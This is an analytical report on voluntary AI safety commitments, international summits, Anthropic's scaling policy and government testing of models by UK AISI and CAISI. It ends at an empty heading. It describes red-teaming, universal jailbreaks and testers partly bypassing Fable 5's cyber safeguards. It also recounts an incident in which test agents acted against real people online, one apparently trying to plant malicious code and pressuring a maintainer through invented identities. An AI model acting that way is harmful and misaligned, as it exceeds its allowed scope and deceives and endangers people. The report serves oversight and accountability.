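Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy sets AI Safety Levels, with safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. The third level, for example, covers models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May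 2025) still describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

Anthropic says the policy changed what it did. To meet the deployment standard for the third level, the company built increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that scan users' inputs and the model's outputs and block dangerous material. It switched on the third level's safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. No outsider can confirm that Anthropic would have built weaker classifiers without the policy, but the requirement did come before the safeguards.

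In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defined as one able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections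 are weaker than theirs. Neither condition covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, where a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage and a promise to pause would matter most.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change:

- If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models.
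- The thresholds proved harder to measure than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer easily argue that the risk is low, but those tests do not establish that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that when models reached dangerous levels, governments would help to impose safeguards on the whole industry.
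- Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The argument about competition is serious, but it applied just as much in September 2023, since any company that promises to pause even if others carry on can foresee that it might fall behind. The evidence about measurement is newer and gives Anthropic a better reason to change its mind.

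In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to have some influence on the company, but says its fundamental design principle is flexibility. A flexible policy gives outsiders fewer firm commitments to hold the company to, which is a loss even if Anthropic's reasons are sincere.

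Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that are easier to check. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals, and grades its own progress on them. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report on the dangers its models pose and the protections in place. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk, at least one outside expert must review a fuller version and publish comments.

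Anthropic has carried out at least part of this. It published its first Risk Report in February 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes detailed arguments about whether its models might act against human intentions. In October it recorded one Roadmap goal as complete, ahead of the January 2027 target. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that the company built an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons safeguards and compared the system's results with those of outsiders competing for rewards. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it, so this is stronger evidence of activity than of independent accountability.

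Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the promise to pause alone. Version 3.1, in April, stated that the company might pause in cases the policy did not cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that it "would strongly consider pausing", which commits the company only to thinking about a pause. Other changes strengthened the policy in some places and weakened it in others. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 reduced the minimum audience for fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 employees, though the rest still get a lightly redacted version.

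On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Reports differ on what was delayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had pushed back the training of its next-generation model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the release, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that delays only a release can keep using the model internally, while a delay in training postpones the model itself.

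Amodei said the decision was proactive and that no safety or security incident had triggered it. It came after more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. Delaying a model is normally costly, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Although a company can evidently pause without having promised to, the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing under stated conditions, even when it would rather not.

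### The promises of late 2026

Governments have continued to ask developers for promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Outside auditors could do the checking that the 2023 commitments lacked, if the companies give them enough access and let them publish what they find.

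In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the document lacks teeth. Mistral's signature is a reason to take that criticism seriously, because the company had not published its Seoul framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Companies have little reason to treat such commitments as binding if they can miss one and still be welcome to sign the next.

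In early December several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to ten principles for responsible development after a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the principles. All three sets of promises are too new to have a record of compliance.

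### Attributed, coincident or symbolic

Many developers red-team their models, watermark content and report on capabilities, but these practices are best classed as coincident changes because each has another plausible cause and no evidence ties it to the White House commitments. With watermarking, for example, many of the companies follow an industry coalition's standards, and six of the eight that make audio or image models sit on its steering committee.

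There is no public evidence that eleven of the companies protect model weights, so their promise to do so counts as a symbolic response, though some may have protections they don't discuss. That label is more certain for the eight companies that showed no rewards for people who report flaws, because a secret reward scheme attracts no reports. Public reporting on safety falls between the two categories. Some companies publish detailed results, but the Gemini dispute suggests that the promise was too loose to control when they publish.

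Increased information sharing with government is easier to attribute to government influence, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) direct access to their models. They needed a government body to sign with, so the credit belongs more to the institute than to the 2023 promise. The other fourteen signatories of that promise had no such agreement by the end of 2024.

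The clearest success for a voluntary commitment is the publication of safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. Nine companies published their first framework after signing the commitment, and several of them probably did so because of it. For most of the nine, however, there is no public evidence that the framework changed how they test or release models.

Developers' promise to governments not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high has so far been symbolic. By December 2025, six companies had written both the development and deployment parts of the promise into their frameworks. Anthropic then withdrew its unconditional version before reaching the safety levels at which it would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic's classifiers and its delay in November 2026 did change its practice, but neither is known to have come from a government's request. The company had committed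 to the classifiers' safety standard before the Seoul summit, and it announced the delay after withdrawing the promise that would have required one.

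## Summits and other convenings

The Seoul summit added a deadline to promises that a government could have requested by letter. Companies had to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. A meeting also brings rivals together, which matters when a company would accept a burdensome safety step only if its competitors did too. Reporters can easily notice when a company is missing from the list of signatories. Afterwards, officials know whom to call at each company.

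Well before a summit, officials decide which companies to invite and negotiate a text with them. The text has to be acceptable to the least willing company whose signature the host wants. One would expect such bargaining to produce qualifiers like "as appropriate", which recur in the Seoul commitments. The host then announces the signatures at the summit, while the press is watching. Afterwards the host has little power over the companies, though it can keep them talking. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute organised a conference for experts from the Seoul signatories before the Paris deadline, as its *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* describes.

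### Bletchley Park and the request for safety policies

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the first summit, at Bletchley Park. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, the week before the summit, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

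The request went to seven companies. MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), a commentary from a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, lists Inflection as the seventh. The government's announcement named only the six that had published. Failing to reply can embarrass a company only if people know it was asked. MIRI thought most of the requests were fine but criticised the government for leaving out independent risk assessment.

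On the day the replies came out, the UK Government also published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, guidance that lists 42 practices in nine areas. The document acknowledges that some developers were already following parts of it, and nobody had to follow the rest. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then had fifteen researchers score the replies against the guidance. A reply earned two points for each practice it clearly met and one for each it might have met, for a maximum of 84.

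| Company | Share of the 84 points |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

Several companies lost points on responsible capability scaling, the government's term for the if-then commitments in a safety framework. Only Anthropic had published such a policy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished one. No company let outsiders inspect its training data, and none showed that it was ready to withdraw a model quickly if people seriously misused it. All six met the government's description of research to advance AI safety, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took this as a sign that the description was too loose.

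The scores rate the companies' written replies rather than their actual practices. Amazon's reply was short, and Anthropic lost points because it seems to have thought a section on training data was about user data. The government published its 42 practices on the same day as the replies, so a low score doesn't mean that a company had studied the guidance and ignored it.

In February 2024, a researcher ran a small test of whether companies were keeping their promise to the British and American governments to let outsiders report flaws in their systems. The researcher sent them test reports. *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave Google and Nvidia perfect scores. Most of the others did so badly that a company could have reached the top five by listing an email address and answering messages.

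The British request produced six documents on a date the government had set, but there is much less evidence that it changed how the companies worked. Anthropic published its scaling policy in the same month as the request, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind said theirs were on the way. The summit may have sped up this work, but the three companies had already started it.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

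Seoul, in May 2024, asked the most of developers. No later summit in the series is known to have asked for as much.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, fifteen months after Britain founded the series, 58 countries called for closer coordination on AI governance and for AI that is "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reports that the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, and that the United States warned against "excessive regulation".

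At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish a framework, and the hosts set a deadline. The next summit, in Paris, was the obvious place to announce which companies had met it, but neither Paris nor the following summit, in New Delhi, is known to have produced an official account. Outside groups such as METR tracked which companies had published.

Delegates from more than 100 countries attended the New Delhi summit in February 2026. More than 85 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank IAPS, points out that the declaration does not mention frontier AI, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the summit that early forms of superintelligence could be a couple of years away.

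In New Delhi, developers promised to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultural settings. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the signatories, along with four Indian developers. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls these promises "a pair of safety commitments". The second could improve safety in practice, since testers who work only in English may miss safeguards that fail in Hindi. But neither promise requires a developer to look for severe risks or to hold back a dangerous model.

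The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the summits' shift in focus from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to AI's real-world impact in New Delhi. Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, but they do want investment and access to the technology. India announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges around its summit. The United States might not have signed a more demanding text. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the American endorsement as a hint that the United States will accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. Switzerland hosts the next summit in 2027, and DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) expects future hosts to stress local impact, economic returns and follow-through on earlier promises.

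### The Hiroshima process

The G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies, started a parallel effort at its own summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. By December its ministers had adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as managing risks and reporting publicly. The G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, for a way to monitor who followed the code. The OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire for this at the Paris summit, and it publishes the answers.

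The questionnaire gives the Hiroshima process a regular follow-up procedure, which the main summits lack. The procedure is light, because the OECD publishes the answers without first verifying them.

Its register held 60 reports at the end of November 2026, 25 from the first round and 35 from that year. At least fifteen of the first-round organisations had filed again. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft filed in both rounds, and OECD (2025) names Google among the first-round filers. The register also includes a Korean preparatory school and the company that runs the Paris metro. Meta and xAI are not on it. No Chinese developer is either, probably because the first round was open only to organisations from countries in the OECD or tied to its AI work. OECD (2026), published in May, lists Mistral among the organisations that had pledged to file, but Mistral's report had not appeared six months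 later.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Many of the 39 questions asked whether an organisation did something, not how, and the answers were correspondingly general. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test results. Most did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The developers of the largest models relied heavily on safety frameworks and system cards they had already published.

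Readers who already follow OpenAI or Anthropic will therefore learn little from the companies' reports. The OECD, however, says the reports offer "unprecedented insight" into the industry. That claim is more plausible for companies such as Japanese telecoms operators, which attract less outside scrutiny than frontier developers.

Bogen and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed people in the field, and found that filling in the questionnaire can help an organisation clarify who is responsible for what and notice gaps. This is useful, especially for a company with immature processes, but it falls far short of changing a test or delaying a release.

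The format also weakens the reputational reward for good practice, because a careful company looks much like a careless one if nobody can compare their reports. Companies with something to hide may prefer this. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, they met objections.

The OECD revised the questionnaire in May 2026. The new version is simpler and has separate questions for companies that build models and companies that only use them. But *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies report on AI risks, points out that it still does not ask which risks an organisation faces or which safeguards address each risk.

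### China's industry commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit, although the organisers had approached several beforehand, according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Seven months later, in December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that works under the guidance of the industry ministry, organised the commitments.

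Signatories of the Chinese text promise safety teams, red-teaming, data security and openness about what models can and cannot do. Some of its wording is identical to Seoul's, and Singer concludes the Seoul text probably inspired it directly. If so, the summit influenced companies that had not signed anything there. But the Chinese drafters left out the most demanding part of the Seoul text, the thresholds that a developer must not cross. Singer suggests the government did not want to appear to over-regulate an industry it was counting on for growth.

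Commitments are also voluntary in a different sense when a ministry backs the organiser. The alliance's recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a company that signs the alliance's commitments has good reason to expect similar requirements in law.

The commitments grew in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, reports that the new version added promises to engage in international dialogue and prevent risks "in frontier fields", without defining those risks. Five more companies joined, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says that DeepSeek was absent from this second round, but Concordia AI describes the new companies as joining the original seventeen.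 DeepSeek's status is therefore unclear.

A state think tank that helps run the alliance later began collecting examples of how companies carry out their promises, and published 43 common practices. Concordia AI found them too generic to reveal much about any one company. According to the official announcement, carried in Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架*, the think tank also planned more disclosure, as well as testing to verify what companies do. Outsiders would learn far more from testing than from another list of practices.

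The strongest sign that foreign safety practice has reached China comes from outside the commitments. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a framework for severe risks, written with Concordia AI, and an evaluation of 18 leading models against the framework's warning signs. The evaluation used testing software made by the UK institute. The evidence on commercial developers is less encouraging. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, while the authorities concentrate on information security and political content. Labs that treat safety this way are unlikely to do much about catastrophic risks until a regulator asks them to.

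### Results or publicity

Defenders of the summits usually credit them with producing government institutes and safety frameworks. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, and the government's Frontier AI Taskforce had already been recruiting specialists for months. This timing suggests that the plan for the institute was well advanced before the summit. The summit gave the government an occasion and an audience for the announcement, and it may also have sped up the decision.

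The summit series contributed more to the creation of China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association launched alongside the Paris summit and mainly represents China in international discussions, so it seems to have little reason to exist without such meetings. Months after the launch, AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own.

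The summits deserve more credit for developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic had one before the Bletchley summit, but the British guidance described the idea to the whole industry. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to adopt frameworks by a set date, which probably led several of them to write their first.

On the three-part scale, the policies published for Bletchley are an attributed change, though only in what companies disclosed. Some of the frameworks that followed Seoul are too. The practices behind these documents are mostly coincident, because companies had often adopted or begun adopting them before a government asked. The Hiroshima reports are an attributed change in paperwork, but for frontier developers they are close to symbolic because much of their content was already public.

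The New Delhi promises are symbolic on severe risks. The Paris summit is not known to have changed developers' safety practice, except by serving as a deadline that had been set earlier. Judging by the public evidence, China's industry commitments are also symbolic, but the ministry behind them could turn them into rules.

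## Government institutes that test models by agreement

Evaluation institutes let government staff examine a model directly, rather than rely on the safety frameworks developers write and the answers they give to the OECD's questionnaire. Britain set up the first, UK AISI, in November 2023. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. Both began as AI safety institutes, but their governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025. Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model or block a model's release.

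### How a test works

The institute and the developer first sign an agreement, often a memorandum of understanding. CAISI's agreements cover tests before release, further assessments afterwards and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

The developer then gives the testers more access than a customer gets. If a model refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, someone with an ordinary account can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the AI Security Institute asked developers for a version of the model without refusal training, the ability to switch other safeguards on and off, a way to train the model further, and regular talks with the engineers who know it best.

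Testers run automated question sets and give the model tasks to carry out as an agent, such as finding text hidden in a computer system. Experts also try to get it to help with harmful tasks. The slowest method is an uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. In 2024 UK AISI was piloting three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result in one tier would trigger the next.

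| Tier | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many risks | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work, new attacks and some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with an uplift study | Several weeks |

A developer about to launch a model may not want to wait several weeks, so UK AISI designs its tests and outlines its report before it receives the model.

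The institute gives its findings to the developer. If the testers have found a way past a safeguard, the developer tries to close it and the testers attack again. The public sees only some of the findings because, as Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, explain in *Our First Year*, the results often contain sensitive material. They also stress that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe.

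The developer gets skilled attackers to test its model, along with some of the government's expertise on weapons and espionage, and it can tell customers that a government has tested its product. The government learns what a model can do before criminals and foreign states can use it. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute's findings reach national security agencies as well as AI companies. Officials can use these findings to prepare hospitals or power companies for new kinds of attack even if the developer changes nothing.

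The institutes don't need an agreement to test a model whose weights are public. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI compared the hacking abilities of open models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro with those of closed ones. But the developer of an open model can't fix the copies people have already downloaded, so these tests inform governments without making the model safer.

### How the institutes gained access

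In early 2024 the press carried complaints that developers were slow to hand over unreleased models, although at Bletchley Park they had welcomed government testing. UK AISI had begun some pre-deployment testing by February, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*, and by November it had evaluated 16 models, including some already public. Late that year it worked with its American counterpart to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

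By December 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 systems. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind that month and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. An agreement does not guarantee that testers see a model in time. UK AISI got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in 2024, under President Biden. The institute, CAISI, kept testing models under President Trump, though many people had expected his administration to turn it from safety towards speeding up AI development. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated the two older ones. It then had agreements with five American developers, but not with Meta, and had completed more than 40 evaluations.

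The companies had at least one reason to sign besides an interest in safety. Axios points out that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release. A voluntary agreement would look attractive by comparison, although the companies must have been negotiating before the reports appeared.

### The faults that OpenAI and Anthropic repaired

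On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what the two institutes had found in its systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the more specific account and covers two pieces of work.

In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and does tasks for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws that, in some circumstances, would have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked it after its release, so customers were probably already using a version with both flaws.

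UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers unfinished versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policies, and the reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked them again.

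The British testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to the ones it describes by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, or retraining its classifiers. It doesn't say that it closed every gap. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, an attack that worked across many harmful requests took sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

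These repairs are the best-documented changes attributed to government influence without new money or binding rules. OpenAI did not know about the two faults CAISI found, the testers showed that an attack worked, and OpenAI made the repair within a day. The evidence is a little weaker for the biological safeguards, because OpenAI and other partners also tested them, for more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns. Some of UK AISI's findings might have come to light anyway, but probably later.

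Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that guard its models. Both institutes tested several versions before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued afterwards. Anthropic gave them models with protection ranging from none to full, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores during attacks. The institutes found a range of weaknesses. Anthropic fixed some individually, but one attack led it to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. A redesign takes more work than a quick fix, so it is stronger evidence of influence, though Anthropic doesn't say how many weaknesses the institutes found or when they found each one.

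Both accounts come from the companies that did the repairs. UK AISI confirmed the collaboration in a short post, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, but referred readers to the companies for details. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* relies on the same two accounts to describe the testing. Nobody outside has checked the repairs. The companies want to look responsible and the institutes want to look useful. A company that chooses which findings to publish also has reason to choose the ones it fixed. Still, OpenAI's account includes an embarrassing fault in a flagship product, and the institutes could have objected publicly if the account were false.

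### Whether safeguards improved across developers

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed systems that leading developers released six months apart. An expert tested each system for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. The requests concerned biological misuse. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

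That is a large improvement, but the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Progress was also uneven. Simple attacks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems, and safeguards against biological misuse were usually much stronger than those against other kinds of harm. Open-weight models remained especially hard to protect.

In a public attack competition, more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into building, testing and deploying them.

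Government testing therefore explains only part of the improvement. The institute links the improvement to three things companies did: trained models to refuse more reliably, added programs that monitor conversations, and put more work into finding and closing universal jailbreaks. Government testers contributed directly to the third, and their findings helped improve the monitoring programs. But Anthropic had committed to stronger safeguards against biological weapons before the institutes tested its classifiers.

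The 2025 testing was most intensive in biology, where safeguards also improved most. This is consistent with testing having helped, but developers and governments may both have concentrated on biology because they feared it most. Developers that already spend heavily on safeguards are also more likely to agree to testing, because they have more to gain from expert attackers and less to fear from their report. UK AISI could help settle whether testing improves safeguards by publishing how many weaknesses it reported to each developer, how many the developer fixed and how many came back.

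### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes UK AISI's own statements about what it found before the release.

UK AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 for hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company's network, the model reached the final goal in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. The institute judged that the model could attack small, poorly protected company networks once inside them. The simulations had no human defenders, so the results are weaker evidence of how it would perform against well-guarded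 networks.

UK AISI also attacked the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers got the model to answer individual questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. The institute described these as interim results from a "compressed testing window" and warned against using the hours its testers took to measure the safeguards' strength. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

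Anthropic based its decision on a larger body of evidence:

- Members of the public had made about 100,000 attempts to get past very similar safeguards on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They found no universal jailbreak and succeeded at only two individual tasks.
- A smaller group had made 2,000 attempts on Fable 5 itself without success.
- Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.
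- When the classifiers flagged a request, most versions of the product passed it to the less capable Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to hold for several days against top experts. Whether they did depends on what counts as holding. The testers got answers to single questions within hours, but when Fable 5 came out they had not found a reliable way to run a complete attack. Anthropic was willing to accept some successful attacks as long as serious ones still took a lot of time and resources. That standard is defensible, but a few more days of testing might have shown whether the model met it.

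A week later a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around the guardrails of both models and that Anthropic had released them regardless. Westminster Brief's record of the exchange, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows that the peer also claimed the weaknesses could let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that UK AISI had tested both models before release and that the government had advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves. She did not say whether anyone in government had asked Anthropic to wait.

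The published findings support part of the peer's claim. The testers had partly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic released the model while they were still working. But UK AISI's published statement on the safeguards concerns hacking, not dangerous substances, and does not advise against release. Anthropic also disclosed the partial bypass, acknowledging at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Quartz reports that the company said neither the two governments nor outside testers had found one.

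There is no public evidence that UK AISI's findings delayed Fable 5 or changed it before launch. Anthropic added a new classifier later in June, but in response to a bypass that Amazon researchers reported. That bypass also led the US government to impose temporary export controls on both models.

### Ministers' defence of voluntary testing

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, defended the voluntary system before MPs on the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he argued that access mattered more than its legal basis. He said that no law gave any country outside the United States access to models before release, and that Britain was the only such country to get closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI at all. He believed Britain had won that access through its testers' skill, so anyone who wanted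 a different system had to show that it would work better.

Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, pointed out that UK AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had only interim results for Fable 5. Narayan denied that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. When pressed on whether Britain could prevent a release, he conceded, "We cannot stop those models". He added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either, so it had to prepare for the risks as well as try to contain them.

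Narayan had a point about expertise, because a law that forced developers to hand over models would achieve little if the government's testers lacked the skill to find problems in them. But the access he was defending depended on the goodwill of foreign companies and, as the events of September showed, of their government. In 2024 ministers had planned to give the institute a basis in law, but by July 2026 Narayan would say only that he did not rule it out.

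Parliament has had trouble questioning the institute. In the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complains to the institute's director that a request to meet in July went unconfirmed for almost two months. Because most test reports are private, MPs depend on the institute and the companies to tell them what the testers found and whether anyone acted on it.

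Another criticism concerns the choice of risks. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it also moved the institute's focus towards security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that ministers no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority. He said it was unclear who would deal with these harms if UK AISI did not. The government's general answer is that existing regulators should handle AI risks in their own sectors. UK AISI has continued to study some effects on society, including persuasion and emotional dependence, but testers who are checking whether a model helps with weapons and hacking are unlikely to tell its developer that it discriminates.

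### The incident in UK AISI's own tests

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AI agents in a hacking test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

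In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI stopped the test within an hour of discovering the problem, but the agents had been acting this way since 25 July. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

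The testers had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the most the models could do. Some of the tasks contained errors that made the intended solution look impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards other methods. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed. The institute had no system for watching the test as it ran. It admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

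UK AISI published its own mistakes, promised stricter internet controls and live monitoring, and said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review. By October it had reported on its security changes and the work remaining. The response was good, but the incident exposed a difficulty with deep access. Testers need models without safeguards to find the most serious dangers, and an institute that handles such models carelessly can cause the harm it exists to prevent. A developer then has a legitimate security reason to refuse access, which is hard to tell apart from a wish to avoid scrutiny.

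### How Britain lost access in September

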